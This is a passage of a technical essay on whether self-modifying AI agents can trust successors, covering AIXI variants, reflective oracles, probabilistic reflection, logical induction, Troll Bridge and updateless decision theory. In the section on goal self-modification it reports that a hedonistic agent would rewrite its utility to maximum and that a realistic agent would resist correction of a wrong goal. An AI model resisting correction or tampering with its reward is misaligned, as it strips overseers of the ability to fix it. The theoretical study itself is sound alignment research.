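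Unlike AIXI itself, the computable version AIXI(t,l) uses proofs. As Schmidhuber explains in *Gödel Machines*, it first examines every proof up to some length and keeps the programs that provably never overrate their own future reward. Each program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per cycle. In every cycle, AIXI(t,l) runs all of these programs, perhaps as many as 2ˡ, and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest self-rating. Its proof searcher never changes, so AIXI(t,l) never has to approve a new one. But if a candidate program rated itself by searching for proofs in the same theory, a general proof that its ratings were never too high would again need the soundness schema.

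One could instead try to embed AIXI by having it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn a trivial environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, its predictions never become reliably correct. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. A rescaled version does learn every deterministic environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that they meant joint AIXI to illustrate the difficulties of embedding, not to solve them.

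### Agents that can change their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model self-modification as an explicit choice in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. They compare three ways of valuing the future.

| Agent | Whose policy does it expect to follow? | Which goal judges the future? | Result |
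|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its present one | the future goal | wants to change its goal |
| Ignorant | its present one | the present goal | doesn't care whether it changes |
| Realistic | the one it installs | the present goal | makes only harmless changes |

A chess program that earns reward for winning might discover a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent gives the command because it judges the future by the new goal, and so expects a total utility of 10, the highest possible with a discount factor of 0.9. An ignorant agent is indifferent to giving the command, so it may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the dualist picture are typically ignorant. A realistic agent doesn't give the command, because it foresees that it would play worse chess if it had nothing to gain from winning.

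Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally in the situations that actually arise. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that change themselves only for a strict gain, while this one also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. A drawback is that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal.

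To see what the proof assumes, consider how a realistic agent values an action:

Q(a) = E[ u + γ · V(π′) ].

Here u is the next step's utility according to the present goal, γ is the discount factor, and V(π′) is the expected future value of the policy π′ that the action installs. The agent knows this value as exactly as its beliefs about the environment allow. It already knows how its successor would respond to every possible history, so it doesn't need to trust the successor. The model doesn't include successors that the agent can't predict, which are the subject of the Vingean principle. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

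The theorem therefore answers a different question from the one Fallenstein and Soares asked. It shows which successors an agent should want if it can evaluate them, but the Löbian obstacle arises when the agent tries to evaluate them. The procrastination paradox doesn't arise either, because the agent would correctly value a policy of waiting forever at 0. Self-reference does still limit the agent in one way. An action names a policy, and a policy assigns an action to every history, so there are always more policies than names, and the agent can never install some policies.

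### Predicting oneself with a reflective oracle

Assuming that an agent knows what every program will do leads to contradictions if the agent is part of its world. In the game of Matching Pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each could predict the other correctly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the losing player could always win by switching. If each tried to predict the other by running its program, neither would finish.

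*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with randomness. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer by itself. The oracle in this paper takes a program M and a number p and reports whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

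The hard case is a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 0.5, then 1 − q would be above 0.5 and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so q would be 1. If q were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so q would be 0. Only q = 0.5 is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes or no at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions simultaneously for every program that finishes with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1.

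An agent needs only one question to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a coin that comes up 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375,

and asks whether this is above 0.5. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. The same method works when the world contains other agents of this kind, or later versions of the agent itself. In Matching Pennies it leads both players to choose heads half of the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.

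The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for such an agent. It can ask directly how a successor will probably act, and the answers are correct by definition, so it doesn't have to justify treating provable statements as true.

The procrastination paradox is harder to exclude, as the button example shows. Suppose the world program runs the agent again each time the agent waits, and ends with a utility of 1 when the agent presses the button. If the agent presses with some fixed positive probability at each step, it will eventually press, so waiting and pressing are both worth 1 and the oracle may answer at random. But if the oracle's answers always make the agent wait, the world program never ends. The definition doesn't restrict the oracle's answers about programs that never end, so it permits this oracle too. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem that these agents choose the best action doesn't cover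 this case, because it assumes that the world program finishes. A deadline would make the program finish, and so would a one-in-ten chance, each time the agent waits, that the world ends with a utility of 0. With that chance, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the oracle has to make the agent press.

Nobody can build an exact reflective oracle, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a program can approximate one. The program's guesses converge on the right answers, though one can never tell how close they are. They use such an oracle to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Researchers at MIRI had earlier used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this reflective AIXI, but its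 computing power is still unlimited, so they find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent has little reason to want a smarter successor if it can already work out anything that successor could.

### When an agent doubts itself

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts as a single history. It chooses its next action by estimating how much reward will follow, given its predictions of its own later actions. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't assume that it will control all its later actions. If radiation corrupts the cleaning robot's choices in certain rooms, a self-reflective agent can learn this and avoid those rooms.

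But it may also doubt itself without good reason. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0, so the best plan is to jump in and swim. But the agent will jump only if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to choosing to swim once it is in the water. Otherwise it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

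This is almost the reverse of the procrastination paradox, in which the agent never presses the button because it relies too much on its later self. The swimmer never jumps because it relies on its later self too little. AIXI would jump, because its formula assumes that it will choose the best action in the water, but the same assumption would lead it to send the robot back into the radioactive room. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs.

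Wyeth hoped to show that a modest amount of explicit self-trust would be enough. His Theorem 1 states that in a deterministic environment, an agent of this kind acts almost optimally if it gives a high enough probability, 1 − δ, to the hypothesis that it is in the true environment and follows its own decision rule. But he has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof needs accurate values for actions that the agent doesn't take, and the agent may underestimate them. He suggests that a special kind of oracle might repair the result, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

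In the swimmer example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.999 to the hypothesis that it follows its own rule and that the rule keeps it on the island. This hypothesis rules out jumping, so the agent can only use the hypotheses that make up the remaining 0.001 to predict what would happen after a jump. If those predict drowning, jumping looks worthless and the agent stays. It trusts itself almost completely and predicts its own behaviour correctly, but it lacks confidence about what it would do after jumping, an action it never takes.

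### Perrier's operators

Unlike these agents, the self-modifying system in Perrier's *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) doesn't choose actions or pursue a goal. Perrier represents it by three operators on its states: an update U, a self-description R, and a discrimination D, which stands for the tests that tell the system's features apart. Two operators commute if their order makes no difference, and the commutator [U, R] = UR − RU measures how far U and R are from commuting.

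His main theorem concerns self-descriptions that the system builds from D and from operators that commute with U. For these,

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …,

where the A's and B's depend on how the system builds R. If U and D don't commute, U and R usually don't commute either, except when the terms happen to cancel or vanish. For a state s, describing and then updating gives URs, while updating and then describing gives RUs. Except for the states that the commutator sends to zero, the two results differ. Perrier sees here the pattern of the liar paradox, and relates it to Jacques Derrida's idea that identity always depends on something outside itself. He also claims that his result generalises the pattern that Fallenstein and Soares found, from proof systems to benchmarks and any other tests by which a system tells its features apart.

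A lamp example shows that this is a different problem. Let U flip the switch, and let D, which serves as the description, keep the state "on" and send "off" to zero. If the lamp is on, describing it and then flipping the switch gives "off", while flipping first and then describing gives zero. The operators don't commute, but the second result is still correct, because the lamp is no longer on. Non-commutation shows that an old description, once updated, needn't match a new one. It doesn't show that the new one is false, or that the system had no justification for the update.

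The Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox also arise where Perrier's problem doesn't. Perrier counts the Gödel machine among systems whose updates leave a fixed background unchanged, because it keeps its standard of proof. But the Löbian obstacle arises exactly when the successor keeps the agent's own theory. In the procrastination paradox, the agent that puts off pressing the button doesn't change at all. It never presses the button, even though its update is the identity operator, which commutes with every other operator.

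## Do the problems disappear when probabilities replace proofs?

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and a theory either proves a sentence or does not. People trust their later judgement on much weaker grounds. Someone who leaves a calculation until morning may be only 99 per cent sure of getting it right. An agent that was nearly, but never fully, certain of its own reliability might likewise approve a successor that reasons as it does, without the soundness schema that Löb's theorem rules out.

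An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs must assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, which allows new versions of the liar paradox. If the agent can trust itself, the procrastination paradox may also return.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz constructed a system of this kind. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, which shows that no expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. Such a language can still contain a function that gives the probabilities of its own sentences.

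Write ℙ(ϕ) for the probability that the system gives to the sentence ϕ. The language includes a symbol, P, that is meant to stand for these same probabilities. The values must be coherent, which means that theorems of some base theory such as ZFC have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and ℙ(ϕ) is always the sum of ℙ(ϕ and ψ) and ℙ(ϕ and not ψ). Coherence alone doesn't connect P with ℙ. As *Walkthrough of definability of truth* points out, a coherent system could give ϕ probability 1 and also be certain that P(ϕ) is not 1. Christiano and his co-authors exclude this with a reflection principle, which holds for every sentence ϕ and all fractions a and b:

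if a < ℙ(ϕ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(ϕ) < b) = 1.

In words, whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does.

The word "strictly" is essential. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3". If ℙ(G) were 0.5, the system would be certain that P(G) is above 0.3 and therefore that G is false, so ℙ(G) would be 0. If ℙ(G) were 0.1, the system would be certain that G is true, so ℙ(G) would be 1. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3. If the principle also covered closed intervals, which include their endpoints, we could set both a and b to 0.3, and the system would be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3. That would make G false, so ℙ(G) would be 0 rather than 0.3. With open intervals, the system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, between 0.29999 and 0.30001, and so on, but is not certain which side of 0.3 it is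 on. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3, because G is true exactly in that case.

To prove that such a system exists, one looks for a coherent assignment of probabilities that is right about itself. A second assignment is right about a first if it gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(ϕ) < b, where P is the first assignment. For G alone, this relation can be drawn as a graph, with the first assignment's probability for G on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If the first gives G less than 0.3, the second must give it 1, and if the first gives G more than 0.3, the second must give it 0. At exactly 0.3, the second can give G any value from 0 to 1. The graph therefore runs along the top, drops down a vertical line at 0.3 and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal, where both assignments give G the same probability.

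Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does the same for all sentences at once, provided the graph contains all its limit points. The open intervals ensure this, because if a probability lies strictly between a and b, so do all probabilities close enough to it. The closed interval that contains only 0.3 lacks this property, because the values 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on approach 0.3 but all lie outside the interval. The reflective oracles that answer at random in borderline cases came out of this work.

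The proof gives no way to compute ℙ. There is also a limit on what the system can believe about itself. Let R be the claim that P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a coherent system that obeys the principle must give R probability 0. One can see why with a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(R → H) < 1":

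1. Suppose ℙ(R → H) were below 1. By the reflection principle, the system would be certain of this, and so certain of H. It would then be certain of R → H as well, which contradicts the supposition. So ℙ(R → H) = 1.
2. Suppose R and H were both true. By H, P(R → H) is below 1. By R, this fact has probability 1 according to P, so H does too, and so does R → H. This is a contradiction, so R and H can't both be true.
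3. The system is certain that R implies H, and also that R rules H out. So ℙ(R) = 0.

The researchers had hoped to start with a small positive probability for the system's own reliability and raise it by repeated updating. This result rules that out, since updating on evidence can't raise a probability of 0. An agent built on this system would trust its probabilities for each sentence, but it couldn't use the general rule as a premise when judging a successor.

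### Where Löb's proof breaks

Stuart Armstrong asked in 2013 whether a version of Löb's theorem holds for systems like this one, so that a system that proves "if Q has a high enough probability, then Q" would also prove Q. He went through Löb's proof step by step and found that it breaks at internal necessitation, the rule that a proof of A yields a proof that A has a proof.

The probabilistic counterpart of this rule needs some slack. A system whose probability for L is exactly 0.95 can't be certain that this probability is at least 0.95, only that it is above 0.94, or above 0.9499. The table shows the effect of 0.01 of slack on a system that proves "if P(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q".

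| Step | With proofs | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | L ↔ (□L → Q) | L ↔ (P(L) ≥ 0.95 → Q) |
| Internal necessitation | □L → □□L | if P(L) ≥ 0.96, it is at least 99% likely that P(L) ≥ 0.95 |
| Consequence for Q | □L → □Q | if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then P(Q) ≥ 0.95 |
| Supposition | □Q → Q | if P(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q |
| Result | □L → Q, which is equivalent to L | P(L) ≥ 0.96 → Q, which is weaker than L |

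In the third line, L is at least 96 per cent likely and its condition at least 99 per cent likely, so both hold with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and together they imply Q. The argument works as far as the last line. In the version with proofs, that line is L itself, so L has a proof and Q follows. With probabilities, it covers only the case where P(L) is at least 0.96, but L also covers probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96, so the system has not proved L. Reducing the slack to 0.0001 narrows this gap, but the proof works only if the slack is zero.

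A system can't simply do without the slack. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a very weak set of axioms becomes inconsistent if we add the principle that whatever has probability 1 has probability 1 of having probability 1. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the principle implies that "λ has probability 1" would also have probability 1. This is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1, which is impossible. So λ does not have probability 1. But that statement is equivalent to λ, so we have proved λ, and whatever is proved has probability 1. The argument only excludes systems that have the principle as an axiom, and leaves open whether the principle might hold in a system that can't prove it.

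Armstrong also showed that the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. Suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Since it proves that 0 is not 1, it can prove that the probability of "0 = 1" is below 0.05. It therefore proves "if '0 = 1' has a probability of at least 0.95, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the condition is false. If the probabilistic version were true, the system would have to prove that 0 = 1. An ordinary theory can't prove that the corresponding condition is false, because it can't prove that it has no proof of a contradiction.

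One very weak version might still hold, in which a system that proves "if A has a probability above 0, then A" also proves A. The counterexample doesn't rule it out, because the system may be able to prove separately that the probability of "0 = 1" is below 0.1, below 0.01 and so on, without proving that it is exactly 0. Armstrong didn't think this version would cause trouble, and an agent would hardly want to treat everything with a positive probability as true.

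The failure of the theorem doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to approve a successor. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove that agents that reason with probabilities approve successors like themselves. The agent also shouldn't accept the probabilistic form of the soundness schema, "if ϕ has a probability of at least 0.95, then ϕ", for every sentence ϕ. If its probabilities are accurate, about one in twenty of the sentences to which it gives a probability of 0.95 are false.

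### Nearly certain that somebody will press the button

Christiano's system allows more self-trust than a proof-based theory can, so one would expect the procrastination paradox to be a danger, and in 2014 Fallenstein showed that it does return. We can reconstruct the argument with agents that are never quite certain. Suppose that pressing the button takes some effort, so each agent presses unless it is at least 99 per cent sure that a later agent will. The agents take their probabilities from ℙ. Let Dₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button".

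1. Suppose that ℙ(Dₙ) is below 0.99 for some n, for example 0.7.
2. If an agent after n + 1 presses, then an agent after n presses, so ℙ(Dₙ₊₁) is at most 0.7.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(Dₙ₊₁) is below 0.99. It is therefore certain that agent n + 1 will press the button.
4. Agent n + 1 comes after agent n, so ℙ(Dₙ) = 1. This contradicts the supposition.

So ℙ(Dₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n. Every agent waits, and nobody ever presses the button. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* uses much the same reasoning to show that a reflective oracle must give probability 1 to a later press even if no agent presses.

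The argument needs trust between agents, an endless series of them, and a goal without a deadline. The trust enters in the third line, as a principle that links the agents' beliefs with their beliefs about those beliefs. The argument doesn't need a soundness schema or an agent that searches for proofs. Being only 99 per cent sure doesn't avoid the problem. Each agent is as confident as the one before it, so the doubt doesn't add up the way a fixed risk of the button jamming at each step would.

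This is the best evidence Fallenstein and Soares had for their wider claim, and it shows that the paradox isn't only about proof. But the second case isn't independent of the first. ℙ is a probability distribution over the possible models of a formal theory, and it gives probability 1 to every theorem. If ℙ(Dₙ) is above 0.99, the system is also certain that agent n waits. So it can be certain of each agent separately that it will wait, and still be 99 per cent sure that some agent will press. Such a press can happen only in a nonstandard model, as in the chains of theories Yudkowsky described.

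Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this combination. If the chance of a press is 0 at every step, then the chance of a press at any time is also 0, because the probability that something happens eventually is the limit of the probabilities that it happens by step n. An agent whose probabilities obeyed this limit condition couldn't also obey the reflection principle for the button sentences, because it would have to be at least 99 per cent sure that somebody presses and certain that nobody does. No assignment of probabilities meets both requirements, much as no assignment of truth and falsehood fits Yablo's endless list.

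The condition is hard to impose on a reasoner that assigns probabilities to all of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function of this kind, named after Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, on the whole language of arithmetic. Such a function gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so a formula that defined it would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. A computable agent therefore can't have these probabilities for every sentence, but it doesn't need them all if it only forecasts observable events, such as whether the button is pressed by a certain step.

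The evidence therefore covers only idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to logical sentences and trust themselves to any precision, not every system that uses probabilities. MIRI's position also depended less on formal logic than its examples suggest. A MIRI researcher, in an exchange published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, rejected the summary that practical reasoners must be "meaningfully analogous" to theorem provers. The systems he had in mind didn't need to resemble theorem provers any more closely than humans do.

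### Trusting one's later beliefs

An agent with Christiano's probabilities has nothing to learn from a successor that uses the same probabilities, because it already knows each one to any precision. Real reasoners improve their beliefs by thinking longer. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes how a computable reasoner could do this, using a market in mathematical sentences.

A share in ϕ pays 1 if ϕ turns out to be true, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for ϕ on that day, ℙₙ(ϕ). A separate program slowly proves theorems. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that such a trader could find, the trader could make unlimited profits by betting on it. A logical inductor therefore eventually learns the pattern,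 often long before the program finds the proofs. Each sentence's price converges to a limit, and the limits are coherent in the same sense as before, with 1 for everything the theory proves and 0 for everything it refutes.

What should such a reasoner think about its later beliefs? Philosophers have discussed a similar question about people since Bas van Fraassen proposed his principle of Reflection in 1984. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* states it, where Pnew is the person's later probability for a hypothesis H,

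if P(Pnew(H) = r) > 0, then P(H | Pnew(H) = r) = r.

Supposing I will later think H is 80 per cent likely, I should now think it is 80 per cent likely. This comes closer than the soundness schema to what a self-modifying agent needs, because it makes the agent defer to its successor's degree of belief without claiming that the successor is always right.

The principle isn't always reasonable. Someone who expects that by midnight they will be drunk and sure they can drive safely shouldn't adopt that opinion at noon. Its defenders argue that anyone who violates it will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Critics reply that this argument assumes people are certain of their own degrees of belief. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) find that the dispute depends on whether people who lack this certainty are known to act reliably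 on their beliefs. This matters for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, because its hardware may fail to carry out what it has concluded.

Self-reference causes a further difficulty. Let H be "my later probability for H will be below 0.3". On the supposition that the later probability is exactly 0.3, H is false, so its conditional probability should be 0 and not 0.3. A logical inductor avoids this in much the same way as Christiano's system, by blurring the boundary. Its self-trust theorem applies to a sequence of sentences ϕ₁, ϕ₂, ϕ₃ and so on, one for each day, and a later day f(n) for each day n. In symbols,

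Eₙ[true(ϕₙ) · w] ≳ p · Eₙ[w].

Here Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n, and true(ϕₙ) is 1 if ϕₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 0 if the later probability of ϕₙ is at most p, rises linearly to 1 as that probability goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. If p is 0.9 and δ is 0.01, a later probability of 0.905 has a weight of 0.5. Roughly, the theorem then means that the reasoner already gives ϕₙ a probability of at least about 90 per cent, conditional on later giving it more than 90 per cent.

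The market gives an intuitive reason for this. Suppose a share's price is 0.60 today and there is good reason to expect 0.70 next week. A trader can buy now and sell next week for an expected gain of 0.10. If this chance kept recurring, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. So prices must come to agree with the best available forecast of later prices.

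This trust satisfies the Vingean principle, since the reasoner defers to a later version of itself that has done more thinking and whose opinions it can't yet predict. But ≳ means only that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows, and the theorem sets no date by which it must be small. An agent deciding on day 1,000 whether to install a particular successor therefore has no guarantee for that day. The theorem also doesn't cover a successor with a different design, because the later beliefs it describes come from the same market after more days of trading.

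Delay can also return. Let C be the sentence "somebody presses the button at some step", and let the agent on day n wait if C's probability that day, ℙₙ(C), is at least 0.99 and press otherwise. The probability of C converges to a limit. If the limit were below 0.99, the probability would be below 0.99 on some day, and the agent would press the button that day. C would then be provable and its probability would converge to 1, contradicting the assumption. So the limit is at least 0.99 whether or not anybody ever presses the button.

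This confidence is justified if somebody does press. But the theorems about limits and self-trust don't rule out an agent that waits every day while remaining 99 per cent sure of a press that never comes. No number of days without a press refutes C. A trader betting against C could buy shares in "not C" at 0.01 each, but a limited stake buys only a limited number, so the trader can't make the unlimited profit that would force the price to change. A logical inductor, like a consistent theory, can stay wrong about a claim that no finite record contradicts. A deadline or a discount would help here too.

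### The troll under the bridge

Löb's theorem can also affect an agent that uses probabilities even when it isn't judging a successor. Demski's *Troll Bridge* gives an example, which he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the purely logical version, the agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic about what each action would be worth and takes the action with the best proven value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Since Peano arithmetic is presumably consistent, the bridge should be safe. But let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the result is −10". One can then argue inside Peano arithmetic:

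1. Suppose that the agent has proved S, and that it crosses anyway.
2. By its own program, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing is worth 10 or 0.
3. Peano arithmetic then proves that crossing leads to two different results, and, since the agent does cross, it is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the result is −10.

This shows that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof, so the agent finds that crossing is worth −10 and does not cross.

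Probabilities don't remove the problem if the agent still believes what it can prove. Suppose it estimates the expected value of each action and takes the one with the higher estimate, except that once in a thousand times it crosses as an experiment. The troll now blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses when its estimates didn't favour crossing. If the agent has proved S, its estimate for crossing is −10, so any crossing goes against its estimates and ends in an explosion. A proof of S would again make S true, so by Löb's theorem S is provable. Over a thousand bridges, the agent stays at home 999 times and is blown up once, and the explosion seems to confirm its estimate. An agent that began with a favourable estimate and never looked for such proofs would cross safely every time and earn 10,000.

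Armstrong's slack doesn't help here, because a proof of S raises the probability of S to exactly 1. Löb's theorem still applies if the agent searches only for proofs of limited length, as a real agent would, because Critch's version covers bounded searches. The mechanism that lets his two programs cooperate hinders the agent here.

The main reply is that the agent confuses what crossing would reveal with what it would cause. *Troll Bridge* compares the case with the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in decision theory in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Someone who gives up smoking because smokers more often have cancer avoids evidence that they have the lesion, but doesn't lower their risk of cancer. Crossing the bridge would likewise be evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, but it couldn't make arithmetic inconsistent. If the agent holds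 the facts of arithmetic fixed when it predicts the result of crossing, it expects the bridge to be safe and crosses.

The reply requires more of the agent with probabilities, because the troll reacts to that agent's own estimate. The agent would have to keep a favourable estimate even if it found a proof of S. If it is built to do so, a proof of S would no longer make its estimate −10, so the Löbian argument fails and the agent crosses safely. But its estimates then no longer follow everything it can prove about its actions, and its designer must decide which proofs it may ignore. Defenders of proof-based agents see no mistake to correct, because they think the agent reasons validly from its own assumptions and the troll merely punishes it for how it reasons.

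## Can an agent that maximises expected utility trust its later decisions?

An agent that maximises expected utility can judge a rewrite like any other action, by what it expects to gain. It doesn't have to prove that its successor's conclusions are true, so it doesn't need the soundness schema. But it does have to assign a value to its future decisions, and if that value is too low, it will want to replace them with something more reliable.

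In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility leaves its later decisions alone. They define trust as not preferring to modify one's later self when given the chance. They prove three main theorems, which they call mathematical sketches, about agents that follow updateless decision theory.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

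Some decision theories don't tile, because an agent that follows them would sometimes want to replace them. Causal decision theory, which rates actions by what they would cause, is one example. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both the box and a small sum lying next to it. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it foresaw that the agent would take the box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the box. But before the prediction, the same agent would have wanted to rewrite itself to take only the box.

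Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows UDT chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In a standard example, counterfactual mugging, a being called Omega that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

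Suppose the coin lands heads. Most decision theories take this into account first and refuse to pay, since the $100 is out of reach. A UDT agent uses its prior, the probabilities it had before any observation. By those, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. An agent that refuses would have been glad, before the toss, of a way to force itself to pay. The UDT agent already does what it would have forced itself to do, so one would expect it to have little reason to modify itself.

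Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. After observing o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

E(u | π*(o) = a),

where u is utility, π* is the agent's policy and E is the expected value according to the prior. His later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy π with the highest value of

E(u | π* = π).

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which an agent chooses between two buttons twice. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second choice, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

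UDT 1.0 treats the other press as something to predict. If it assigns a probability of 0.2 to pressing green on the other occasion, pressing green now is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4, so it presses red. It would press green only if that probability were above one third. This happens because the agent knows which occasion it is. If the two occasions looked the same, UDT 1.0 would choose one response for both, and it would choose green.

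### Why the first two theorems are unsatisfying

No theorem about tiling can hold in every world, because a world could penalise agents for staying as they are. The theorems must therefore assume that the world is fair. A fair world may penalise agents for walking east, since they can walk elsewhere, but not for the kind of processor they run on or the programming language they are written in.

This can be made precise by defining an "effective" policy for any policy that includes self-modifications. The effective policy behaves exactly as the original would but modifies nothing. It directly includes the changes in behaviour that the self-modifications would cause, and it replaces each self-modification with a harmless action that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that would have used a soldering iron on its own circuits only pretends to. Policy fairness is the assumption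 that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

Theorem 1 follows immediately and states that if the world is fair in this sense, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the effective version of that policy is just as good. This theorem and the others allow ties, so an agent may still rewrite itself when it expects to lose nothing by doing so.

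Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation. This isn't feasible for a powerful agent, and it leaves the agent with no later decisions to trust. The theorem therefore doesn't address the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 is a better test because it leaves its other responses open. But the agent with the two buttons does better by rewriting itself. Pressing green now and altering its circuits to press green next time is worth $10, compared with $4 for the best ordinary action. Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. The assumption fails for the two buttons because pressing green twice is the better policy, but green looks worse than red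 on each occasion.

Given fairness and coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did. The effective version of its policy would be equally good, so by coordination the harmless action in that version would look at least as good as the self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with this proof, because the agent trusts itself only through what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, not because of how it makes them.

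### Trusting a choice before knowing it

Theorem 3 also concerns UDT 1.0, but here the agent reasons about its own way of deciding. Imagine a robot that can charge its battery in the morning and has to take a short or a long route in the evening. It could instead spend part of the morning soldering its circuits so that it will take the short route. These invented values include the harmless action of pretending to solder:

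| Morning | Short route in the evening | Long route in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Pretend to solder | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The theorem compares soldering with the best harmless morning action in six steps.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soldering in the short route is worth the same as pretending to solder and then taking the short route: 0.8. | Fine-grained fairness |
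| 2 | This is at most the value of the best harmless morning action followed by the short route: 0.9. | Pretending is one of the harmless actions. |
| 3 | This is at most the value of the best pair of a harmless morning action and an evening action: 0.9. | The short route is one of the evening actions. |
| 4 | This is at most the value of the best harmless morning action followed by "whichever evening action belongs to the best pair". | Faith in joint argmax |
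| 5 | This equals the value of the same morning action followed by "whichever evening action looks best by itself". | Action coordination |
| 6 | This equals the value of that morning action with nothing added about the evening. | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

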